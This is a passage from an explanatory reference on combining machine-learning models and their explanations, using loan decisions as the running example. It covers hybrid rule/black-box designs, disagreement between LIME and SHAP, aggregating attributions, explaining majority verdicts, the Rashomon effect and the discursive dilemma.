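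The benefit depends on whether a single tree is already good enough. In spam detection, a single tree was right 92.5% of the time, a hybrid that sent at most a quarter of cases to XGBoost 95.0%, and XGBoost alone 95.3%. On the home-equity loans described earlier, the tree was right 70.5% of the time, the hybrid 70.6%, and XGBoost 71.2%, with a standard error of about one point. A lender with data like these has little reason to add a black box.

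Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, reverse the order. Their black box classifies a case when its confidence is above 60%, and learned rules with exceptions classify the rest. They tested four types of black box on five medical and biological datasets. The hybrid was significantly more accurate than the black box alone in six of the 20 combinations and significantly less accurate in two.

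The hybrid improved accuracy most when the black box was weak. On a dataset about where proteins sit in a bacterial cell, it raised the accuracy of a support vector machine (a model that draws a boundary between two classes) from 57.1% to 87.5%. But the rules alone were 95.2% accurate, and they matched or beat the hybrid in four of the six combinations where the hybrid helped. Both significant losses occurred with random forests that were already more than 96% accurate, because the rules overrode some correct predictions.

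### A black box as an adviser

A black box can also help people improve a readable model without deciding any cases itself. Gadzinski and Castello did this with the British loans, starting with a five-question tree that asked about time in the job, past defaults, type of job, savings and home ownership. They then plotted how the default risk predicted by their ten networks changed with each answer and with pairs of answers.

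In the plots, type of job mattered less than the tree implied, so Gadzinski and Castello swapped the questions about job and home ownership. They then added two conditions based on the pairs. Applicants with five to ten years in their job now needed a clean repayment record, and those who reached the last question needed some savings as well as a fixed job.

| Tree | Accuracy | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters refused |
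|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 76.1% | 63.5% |
| Questions reordered | 76.6% | 92.4% | 36.4% |
| Reordered, with two new conditions | 76.6% | 90.2% | 41.9% |

The new trees' higher accuracy is misleading because it comes partly from approving more people. Since 71% of borrowers repaid, approving everyone would have been 71% accurate. Out of 1,000 applicants, the final tree approves about 100 more borrowers who repay than the original tree does, but also about 63 more who default. The lender gains only if a default costs less than about 1.6 times what a repaid loan earns. Defaults usually cost much more than that, so many lenders would do better with the original tree.

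The problem may be that Gadzinski and Castello designed the original tree to give equal weight to both kinds of error but trained the networks for overall accuracy. When they trained the networks to balance the two errors instead, the results supported the original order of the questions. A black box used to guide the design of a readable model therefore needs the same objective as that model.

### How division compares with voting

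The two designs prevent different errors, though neither helps when every model is wrong. A vote can correct a juror's mistake on any case if enough of the others are right. Division can avoid a mistake only if training has found a recognisable group of cases on which one model does better. If the network's errors are scattered among applicants with nothing in common, no short rule can pick out those applicants. But division can protect a strong model from being outvoted. If only the network has learned how savings affect risk, the lender can give it all the cases where savings matter, whereas in a vote the tree and the points score could overrule it.

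Division also gives some applicants a much better explanation. When a rule decides a case, that rule is the actual reason, and the lender can quote it. The other applicants get a post hoc explanation of the network, which may not reflect how the network reached its decision. Under a majority vote, the lender has no single rule to quote to anyone, even when two of the three jurors are interpretable.

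High transparency doesn't guarantee that the right people get readable explanations. Both rules in Wang and Lin's income model predict a low income, so every high-income prediction comes from AdaBoost. The problem would be worse for a lender whose rules only approved loans, because all its refusals would come from the black box, and refused applicants are the people it owes an explanation.

Dividing cases usually takes less computation, since a hybrid with 70% transparency runs its black box on only 30% of cases. The saving is trivial for a small network that scores loans but can be large for language models, as with the cascades in the previous section. Wielinga and Heyninck's version saves nothing, because it runs both models on every case.

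Wang and Lin's method aims to give the rules the cases where a simple model is good enough, so the hard cases usually go to the black box. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on its cases could be more than ten times the simple model's on the rest. The applicants most likely to get a wrong decision are then the least able to check it. Wielinga and Heyninck's design avoids this by giving the uncertain cases to the rules, but the black box then gives the confident verdicts.

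A hybrid can also give readable decisions to some groups of people more often than to others. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues measured what share of each age, gender and racial group received a readable decision from four kinds of hybrid. The gap between groups was usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases, and in several tests it approached 100 percentage points. On the Florida data, Wang and Lin's method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups. Limiting the gap to five points during training greatly reduced it on new cases, with little effect on accuracy. But which model decided a particular person's case was still often arbitrary, because equally accurate hybrids divided the cases differently.

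Finally, when cases are divided, only one model assesses each case unless the lender adds a second check. The simplest check is to run the network on some or all of the cases that the rules decide, and to pass any disagreements to a loan officer. This works best if the network was trained before the rules. A network trained afterwards will have been fitted mainly to the other cases, so its disagreement with the rules is weaker evidence of a mistake.

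A second opinion on the network's cases is harder to get, because no rule applies to them. The lender needs another model that can classify every application, such as the two-question tree. Even then, someone has to act when the two models disagree. In one of Wielinga and Heyninck's breast cancer cases, the network correctly classified a tumour as malignant while the rules classified it as benign. The system kept the network's classification because its confidence was high, but the explanation from the rules supported the wrong answer.

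## Combining several explanations of one model

A lender that combines LIME, SHAP and similar explanations of its network's decision is using the explanation methods as a jury. But the jury's accuracy is hard to check, because the true explanation of a network's output is unknown.

### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Almost all of them (22) nearly always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most of them counted each of these as a disagreement:

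- the methods pick different top features, usually the top five to ten;
- the top features are the same but in a different order;
- a feature raises the predicted risk according to one method and lowers it according to another;
- two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places.

Differences in the attribution values themselves didn't count. All but one of the data scientists thought these values couldn't be compared, because methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate them differently.

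Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. On a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

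They also asked 25 researchers and engineers which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the two, people chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were based on intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows whether the explanation matches the model. Intuition is especially risky because if a network relies on race, the explanation that looks wrong may be the faithful one. Of the 14 people who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two would measure faithfulness.

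Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what a method compares the input with. Suppose the network's predicted risk falls by 4 points for each year in the job, up to five years, and then stays level. Our applicant has seven years. Three attributions for time in the job are all correct:

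- Gradient × input, which multiplies the rate of change at the applicant's own value by that value, gives 0, because one year more or less makes no difference.
- Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero years gives −20 points.
- Integrated gradients with a baseline of four years gives −4 points.

Each number answers a different question. Their average, −8, doesn't answer any of them.

### Averaging

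Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, rescale each explanation so that its attributions add up to one, then average the explanations. They also tried dividing each feature's average by its standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so that features whose attributions vary more between methods count for less.

The guarantee for averaging explanations assumes that a single true explanation exists. Under that assumption, Krogh and Vedelsby's result for predictions also applies to explanations, so the averaged explanation never has a larger error than the methods have on average, but it can have a larger error than the best method.

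In practice it did better than that. Rieger and Hansen tested five image-recognition networks by replacing parts of each picture, starting with those the explanation ranked most important, and measuring how early the network's output fell. A higher score means the explanation found the important parts sooner.

| Network | Best single method | Its score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 |
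| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | Guided backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 |

The best single method changed from network to network, so averaging also saves the user from guessing which one to use. On MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits, the average performed only about as well as the best method. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the scores in the table by at most half a point, probably because the added constant was ten times the typical standard deviation.

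Averaging also made explanations harder to manipulate. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the network's output stays the same but the explanation resembles a chosen target, which could hide a bias. Such attacks raised the correlation between the explanation and the target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by 0.54 for an average of three methods, even though the attacker knew which methods were averaged.

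### Reducing sensitivity

Two applicants with nearly identical details and the same verdict should get similar explanations. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines sensitivity as the amount by which explanations differ between such neighbours. It proves that a weighted average of two explanation methods is at most as sensitive as the weighted average of their sensitivities. If one method has a sensitivity of 0.2 and the other 0.6, an equal mix has a sensitivity of at most 0.4.

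This guarantee, too, is only relative to the average method, so the mix could be twice as sensitive as the better method alone. When Bhatt and colleagues looked for the weights that minimise the bound, one method got all the weight, which amounts to choosing a method instead of combining them. *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations* (Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa, 2021) reports a similar result in practice. Its mix of LIME and SHAP, weighted by quality scores that mostly reflected stability, was no more stable overall than SHAP alone.

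Bhatt and colleagues had more success combining explanations of several cases. Their method averages the SHAP attributions of the past cases most similar to the new one, giving closer cases more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records.

They measured the sensitivity and complexity of these averages but not their faithfulness, and an explanation can easily have low sensitivity without being faithful. For example, an explanation that never changed would have zero sensitivity but would be useless to applicants. If the network refused our applicant but approved most similar people, an average of the explanations for those people would mainly explain their approvals.

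### Weights fitted to each prediction

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) combines explanations in a weighted average, with new weights for every prediction. To measure faithfulness, the method alters the input many times and compares the change in output predicted from the attributions with the actual change. The average squared difference is called infidelity. A standard solver finds the weights that minimise it, subject to the constraints that no weight is negative and that they add up to one.

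In the SHAP example at the start of this reference, removing the missing savings lowers our applicant's predicted risk by 36 points, from 58% to 22%. SHAP attributes 33 points to the missing savings. If another method attributed 43, weighting SHAP by 0.7 and the other method by 0.3 would produce exactly 36. But if the other method attributed 25, no weighted average could exceed 33, so SHAP alone would do best on this test. Fitted weights can't correct an error that all the methods make in the same direction. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend a diverse set of methods.

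Their guarantee is stronger than the one for plain averaging. On the chosen measure, the best weights can't do worse than the best single method, because giving that method all the weight is always an option. In practice the weights come from a limited number of altered inputs, and Decker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting loss stays below a bound that halves each time that number quadruples.

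They fitted the weights on 50 alterations per image and tested them on 200 new ones. The table gives the infidelity (lower is better) for five networks.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

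The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though sometimes only slightly. Rieger and Hansen had found the opposite with other methods and another measure, so the result seems to depend on the set-up.

Improving one property can worsen another. On VGG16, weights fitted only for faithfulness gave an average sensitivity of 0.644, compared with 0.515 for the least sensitive single method. Fitting them for both faithfulness and sensitivity lowered it to 0.456. The weights also varied from image to image, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A lender using this approach would explain its decisions to different applicants with different mixes of methods, so a difference between two refusal letters might come from the mix rather than the network.

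### Voting on rankings

Attributions from different methods are on different scales, but their rankings can be combined directly. In a Borda count, each method gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it, and the feature with the most total points comes first. The table shows a Borda count for an invented applicant. Each method's attributions are rescaled to percentages, ignoring their signs.

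| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Gradient × input | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 40% | 35% | 10% | 28.3% | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Repayment record | 30% | 40% | 6% | 25.3% | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Home ownership | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33.3% | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Time in job | 20% | 15% | 4% | 13.0% | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

The average puts home ownership first because of one extreme value, from gradient × input. The Borda count puts it third, since the other two methods rank it last. The Borda ranking is better only if gradient × input is wrong about this applicant. If gradient × input is the only faithful method, the other two have outvoted it, as two weak jurors can outvote a strong one. The Borda count also ignores margins, so a feature that comes first by a wide margin gets the same points as one that barely comes first.

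### When voting beats the best explanation

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (presented in April 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested the Borda count and three other voting rules. They applied ten explanation methods to two types of network on four image datasets, one of everyday objects (ImageNet) and three of medical images. Each method ranked small square patches of the image by importance.

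The theory behind these rules treats each ranking as a noisy copy of one true ranking. The rankings must be independent, and larger errors must be exponentially rarer:

P(ranking) ∝ e^(−γd)

Here *d* is the ranking's distance from the true one, and γ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Since nobody knows the true ranking, Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place and filter the explanations as follows:

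1. Keep only the top few explanations and combine them by voting.
2. Measure how far each of them is from the combined ranking.
3. Check whether the distances fit the formula, and use the smallest group for which they do.

The next table shows results for one of the networks, ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. The score reflects how well the network still classifies images after the 20 most important patches are removed, so lower is better.

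| Combination | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda, all ten methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Other voting rules, all ten methods | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Other voting rules, filtered | 0.30–0.32 | 0.48–0.49 |

Without filtering, every combination did worse than the best single explanation on ImageNet, and most did worse on DermaMNIST. With filtering, all four voting rules did better than the best single explanation on both datasets. But when Xu and colleagues measured changes in the network's predictions instead of its accuracy, the best single explanation still did better than the filtered votes on ImageNet, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better).

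It is also unclear why filtering helps. It removes weak explanations as well as those that don't fit the formula, and removing the weak ones might be enough to explain the improvement. A plain average of the filtered explanations would have helped separate these effects, but the published results include only an average of the unfiltered ones. Xu and colleagues also don't say how they choose the top explanations. If they used scores on the test images, the comparison favours the filtered votes.

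Their result on independence is puzzling. They trained networks on separate parts of the data, explained each network with several methods and combined the explanations. The combined explanations were no better than those from networks trained on the same data. They conclude that a lack of independence does little harm in practice, whereas shared errors severely limit juries that vote on verdicts. One possible reason is that separate training data didn't make the explanations very independent. The networks still learned the same task, and the researchers applied the same explanation methods, with the same assumptions, to every network.

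### Why agreement is weak evidence

Some methods agree because they calculate nearly the same thing. Sarpong and Commey list several such cases. For example, DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients when the changes in the input are small, and layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input on some networks. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and that both consistently disagreed with integrated gradients. A vote that includes both plain gradients and SmoothGrad therefore counts nearly the same evidence twice.

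A user can instead test explanations against the model itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for features inside a neural network by comparing SHAP's attributions with the measured effects of changing those features. Most of the apparent links between the attributions and the effects disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

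However, tests of faithfulness also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the features that an explanation selects and checks whether the output stays the same. Comprehensiveness removes those features and checks how far the output falls.

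For example, suppose a network starts at a 10% risk, adds 50 percentage points if the applicant has no savings, a past default or both, and adds 30 for a short time in the job. It predicts a 90% risk for an applicant with all three problems. One explanation of this prediction is the lack of savings, and another is the short time in the job.

| Reason named | Risk with only this problem | Risk without this problem |
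|---|---|---|
| Missing savings | 60% | 90% |
| Short time in job | 40% | 60% |

The missing savings score better on sufficiency than the short time in the job, because that problem alone brings the risk closer to 90%. But removing the missing savings doesn't change the risk while the past default remains, so the short time in the job scores better on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the explanation. For example, a lender might prefer comprehensiveness if its refusal letters should tell people what to change. The claim that a combined explanation is "better" therefore needs a named measure and a reason for using it.

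### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another way to remove disagreement is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

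Agreement rose even between methods that the penalty didn't cover. On Californian housing data, with the setting at 0.5, SmoothGrad and LIME put pairs of features in the same order 79% of the time, up from 56%. The next table shows how much accuracy was lost at the same setting.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
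| Californian housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity prices | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

Training for agreement barely reduced the network's performance on the bank data, but on the housing data the network lost about half its lead over logistic regression. The training also made the networks behave more like linear models, for which these explanation methods give more similar results. That can't be the only reason agreement improved, because another technique made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement.

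Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had become meaningless. They added random features to the data and counted how often a random feature appeared among an explanation's top five. In most tests the rate fell or barely changed, but for SHAP on the housing data it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, so greater agreement came with worse explanations in that case.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that consensus can serve as a sanity check on explanations, but it is less informative when the model has been trained to produce it. The explanations also describe the new network, so a lender can't use them to explain why an older one refused somebody. On data like the housing set, the lender could instead give up another 1.6 points of accuracy and use the logistic regression, which needs no post hoc explanation.

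## Explaining a verdict reached by several models

The methods in the previous section explain one model at a time, so each explanation only has to match one computation. A jury's verdict comes from several models, which may reach their outputs in different ways. Whether one explanation can describe that verdict depends mainly on how the lender combined those outputs.

### Averaged probabilities

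Combined explanations work best when the jury averages its members' probabilities. SHAP attributions are estimates of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among its contributors. Shapley values are linear, so the average of the jurors' attributions is exactly the attribution for the averaged probability. If φᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature *i* in model *f*, then for jurors f₁, f₂ and f₃:

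φᵢ((f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/3) = (φᵢ(f₁) + φᵢ(f₂) + φᵢ(f₃))/3

When SHAP reveals a feature, the averaged probability changes by the average of the changes in the three jurors' probabilities. This is true at each step of every order in which the features can be revealed, so after averaging over all the orders, the jury's attribution for a feature is the average of the jurors' attributions. If the jury uses a weighted average, the attributions need the same weights as the probabilities. All the jurors also need the same reference data.

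The table shows the calculation for our applicant, in percentage points of default risk. The figures for the tree and the score are invented, and each model's average output is 30%.

| | Tree | Score | Network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Seven years in job | −5 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| Clean record | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| No savings | 0 | +3 | +33 | +12 |
| Rented home | 0 | +6 | 0 | +2 |
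| Predicted risk | 20 | 30 | 58 | 36 |

The last column correctly explains the averaged risk of 36%, but it doesn't describe any of the three models. The missing savings add 12 points to the average, and 11 of those come from the network.

Many merging methods rescale each model's attributions before averaging them, which breaks the guarantee. Suppose the lender scales each juror's attributions so that their squares sum to one. The clean record then has the largest average by magnitude (−0.47), ahead of the missing savings (+0.44). This scaling gives the tree's small attributions as much weight as the network's large ones, although the network moved the averaged risk far more.

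### Majority votes

The guarantee doesn't extend to a majority vote. Suppose two jurors decide only on savings and refuse everyone without them, while a third refuses everyone with a past default. All three refuse an applicant with no savings and a past default. If we compare this applicant with someone who has savings and a clean record, the missing savings fully explain two of the refusals and the default explains the third. Averaging these explanations assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to the missing savings and one-third to the default.

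But the default had no effect on the joint verdict. The two jurors that use savings always agree, so they outvote the third whenever it disagrees. The Shapley values of the majority verdict are therefore 1 for savings and 0 for the default. The averaged figures correctly explain the share of jurors that voted to refuse, because that share is an average, but not the yes-or-no verdict that the lender derives from it.

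To avoid the mistake, the lender can treat the whole jury as one model and run SHAP on its final verdict. This works with any combining rule, though SHAP has to run all three jurors on every altered application. The result is still a post hoc explanation, even if two of the jurors are interpretable.

### Three models with three explanation methods

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, merged explanations of three very different models. Each model got its own explanation method:

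- A nearest-neighbours model gives a new case the commonest class among the most similar past cases. To explain it, the researchers took the closest past cases from each class and compared their distances on every feature. A feature supports the prediction if the new case is closer on it to the predicted class than to the other class.
- For a random forest of 25 decision trees, they followed the new case down each tree. For each feature, they added up how mixed the training cases were at the splits that used it. They did this separately for the trees that agreed with the forest's prediction and those that didn't, then took a weighted difference.
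- For a neural network they used DeepLIFT, which compares the output with that for a reference input and traces the difference back to the features.

They then combined the three explanations as follows:

1. Rescale each explanation so that the squares of its attributions add up to one.
2. If one model disagrees with the other two, reverse the signs of its attributions, so that all three explanations concern the same answer.
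3. Average the attributions for each feature.

In the loan example, the network's attributions would at first measure support for refusing, so the missing savings would have a large positive number. After the reversal, that number would be negative and count against lending. The reversal works only for yes-or-no questions, where evidence against one answer is evidence for the other.

The next table shows how stable the explanations were on five datasets. Vascotto and colleagues altered each case slightly, without changing the prediction, and measured the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. A score of 100% means the features stayed in the same order.

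| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Bank marketing | 52.3% | 73.5% | 78.7% | 65.8% |
| Home-equity loans | 71.0% | 80.6% | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Cancer | 83.3% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 84.9% |
| White wine | 69.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% | 66.7% |

The combined explanation's stability was between 0.7 and 9.6 points below the average of the other three on every dataset, although Vascotto and colleagues describe it as equal to that average. They left out LIME and SHAP because both were much less stable, scoring at most 56% and 36% respectively on the same networks.

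The study also tested whether explanations are more stable when the models agree. The measure is the chance that a case on which all three models agree has a more stable explanation than a case on which one disagrees, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Cases with a dissenter | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 198 of 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
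| Bank marketing | 71 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Home-equity loans | 142 of 500 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Cancer | 4 of 50 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| White wine | 24 of 200 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The combined explanation was slightly better than guessing on three datasets and no better on the wine data. Its high score on the cancer data depends on only four disagreements. The network's score of 0.05 on the wine data means its explanations were almost always more stable when the models disagreed, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

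A simpler measure of agreement uses the models' verdicts without their explanations. When all three models agreed about a bank customer, 91% of the slightly altered copies received the same three verdicts, compared with 49% to 70% when one model disagreed. The pattern was similar on the wine data, but the difference was small on the income data and inconsistent on the home-equity loan data.

Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the models' attributions can hide an important feature. If two models give a feature an attribution of *v* and the third gives it −2*v*, the average is zero, as if no model had used the feature. This is misleading when explaining a majority verdict, because the feature pushes two of the three models towards the same answer. Zero would be correct if the models' scores were averaged, since the effects would cancel out. The researchers suggest developing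 a more sophisticated rule.

The paper calls the combined explanation "trustworthy" but tests only its stability and its link with agreement. Nobody yet knows whether the explanation is faithful to any of the three models or to their joint verdict.

### Explaining the data instead

A merged explanation that fits none of the models may still describe the data they learned from. Researchers can test this only on data whose underlying rule they know.

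For *WISCA* (2025), Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés created six such datasets. In one of them, a formula computed the outcome from four features, and the other 56 were noise. They trained six types of model on each dataset, including a logistic regression, and explained the models with methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They merged the methods' results separately for each model, so the experiment compares the models' explanations without combining them.

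WISCA, their merging formula, first rescales each method's attributions to run from 0 to 1. When a method explains individual cases, the formula averages its attributions over all the cases, giving more weight to confident predictions. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*, the weight is:

1 − 4p(1 − p)

A prediction at 99% gets a weight of 0.96, while the network's 58% for our applicant would get 0.03. The result ranks the features for a model as a whole, so it can't explain why one person was refused. Borderline cases, which applicants are most likely to dispute, also have the least influence on the ranking.

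WISCA ranked the right features at the top in four of the six datasets. A simpler rule, counting how often each feature appeared near the top of a list, did as well or better on three datasets but worse where one of the models had learned poorly. Merging by geometric mean failed because a single attribution of zero makes the whole product zero. On these simple datasets, the coefficients of the logistic regression, a readable model, ranked the features about as well as WISCA without any merging, except on one dataset where WISCA did better.

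An explanation scores well on this test if it finds the features used to generate the data, whether or not the model used them properly. In an earlier experiment with the same formula and 60 features, Banegas-Luna and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbours model accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the outcome. An explanation that lists the four correct features for such a model describes the data well but may make the model look better than it is.

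Keeping the models' explanations separate can also reveal faults. On real data about cervical cancer, three of the six models relied mainly on the Schiller test, in which a doctor stains the cervix with iodine to find abnormal cells. The other three also gave weight to the record's ID number, which should have nothing to do with cancer. Averaging the explanations of all six models would have made the ID number look less important and the fault easier to miss.

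In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) did merge explanations across models, on a much larger scale. They used 81 models that recognise everyday objects and 85 that recognise bird species. For each photo, they applied the same explanation method, either LIME or SmoothGrad, to every model, then rescaled and averaged the results. The bird photos came with outlines of the birds, and the averaged explanation matched those outlines better than any single model's explanation did. Random groups of 15 models did nearly as well as all 85.

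More accurate models also tended to have explanations closer to the average. With LIME, the correlation was 0.81 for everyday objects and 0.91 for birds. But there was no positive correlation among 16 object-recognition models from one family, so closeness to the average may not help a buyer choose between similar models.

Li and colleagues conclude that the consensus explains the data, not the individual models. Even as a description of the data, it depends on what most of the models have learned. If most of them used the sea in the background to recognise gulls, the consensus would highlight the sea. The outlines show where the bird is, so a faithful explanation of a model that relied on the background would get a low score. Most of the photos had one main object, which made it easier for the models to agree on what mattered.

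### The Rashomon effect

A consensus explanation describes the data well only if the data favour one set of features. Often they don't, and equally accurate models can rely on different features. This is called the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

For example, suppose 95% of a lender's past borrowers either had both savings and a home or had neither. One model refuses everyone without savings, and another refuses everyone without a home. They give the same verdict on 95% of past cases, so their accuracies can differ by at most five percentage points. Both refuse a new applicant who has neither. Saving money would change only the first model's verdict, and buying a home would change only the second's. Averaging the two models' feature importances would give savings and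 home ownership half each, without showing that each model uses only one of them.

In *Ensemble Learning through Rashomon Sets*, Zuin and Veloso use the effect to choose jurors. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most a chosen amount above a reference model's, and the Rashomon ratio is the set's share of all possible models. They train many models on random selections of features, keep those in the Rashomon set, group them by their SHAP explanations, and put one representative of each group on the jury. If jurors with contrasting explanations still agree on new cases, Zuin and Veloso take this as a sign that the new data resemble the training data.

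They tested juries of decision trees on nine datasets and report that the juries beat the alternatives whenever the Rashomon ratio was at least 5%, but their own figures are less favourable. Of the seven datasets with such a ratio, the jury was clearly ahead on one, slightly ahead on two, tied for first on two, and second or lower on two. On the other two datasets, where the ratio was below 0.5%, it did worse than the best alternative.

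The separate explanations were useful to a steel company that worked with Zuin and Veloso. The method produced several explanations for surface defects, and metallurgists rejected those that made no physical sense. Averaging all the explanations would have mixed the plausible ones with the rejected ones. The company turned the remaining explanations into production rules and reported over 50% fewer defects of one type. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the plant may have contributed.

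### When the reasons contradict the verdict

A lender could have the jurors vote on the reasons for a decision instead of merging their attributions. Suppose it lends only to applicants with a stable income and a clean repayment history. Juror B doesn't count a history as clean if it includes a late phone bill, and juror C counts freelance income as unstable.

| | Stable income? | Clean history? | Verdict |
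|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | yes | yes | lend |
| Juror B | yes | no | refuse |
| Juror C | no | yes | refuse |
| Majority | yes | yes | refuse |

The majority's findings contradict its verdict, even though each juror is consistent. Most jurors rate the income as stable and most rate the history as clean, yet most vote to refuse. If the lender follows the majority verdict, it has no reason for the refusal that is supported by most jurors. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

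Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, on linked questions like these, no rule for combining the judgments of two or more jurors can meet all of the following conditions:

- it works for every consistent set of answers that each juror might give;
- it treats all jurors equally;
- it settles each question using only the jurors' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question;
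- it always answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

A lender therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. It could follow the best single juror, which gives up equal treatment. It could require unanimity on every question, which would leave some questions unanswered. Or it could let the jurors vote on the two reasons and work out the verdict from the results, which gives up the third condition because the jurors' own verdicts no longer count. In the example, the applicant would then get the loan, although two of the three jurors would have refused it.

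Voting on reasons is not always more accurate than voting on verdicts. Suppose each of three jurors is right 80% of the time on each of the two questions, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often the jury makes the right decision.

| Applicant's true situation | Voting on reasons | Voting on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income and clean history | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of the two | 90.7% | 93.1% |
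| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

A jury that votes on reasons approves more of the qualified applicants than one that votes on verdicts, but it refuses slightly fewer of the unqualified ones. A juror votes to lend only if it finds both conditions met, so a mistake about either one makes it vote against a qualified applicant. When jurors vote on each condition separately, the others can outvote that mistake.

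Voting on reasons also gives the lender a reason to state in a refusal letter. But among applicants who meet only one of the two conditions, 10.4% would be correctly refused and get a letter citing a problem they don't have.

The jury in the loan example couldn't vote this way, because its members don't answer the same intermediate questions. A lender would have to train several models to judge income and several to judge repayment history, then apply a short written rule to the results. People could read that rule even if the models were black boxes.

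### Resolving conflicts between rules

*Explainable Ensemble Classification Model based on Argumentation* (Abchiche-Mimouni, Amgoud and Zehraoui, 2023) proposes settling conflicts between the models' rules before any application arrives. Existing programs extract if-then rules from each model, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for how certain it is. Experts can add their own facts and rules, which have a weight of 1 and can block the models' rules.

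Two rules conflict if the same case could trigger both but they lead to different answers. In each conflict, a rule defeats the other if its weight is at least as high. The system then looks for sets of rules that contain no conflicts and defeat every rule outside the set. There may be several such sets, and the cautious version keeps only the rules that appear in all of them. It returns "undecided" when a case triggers none of the rules it kept.

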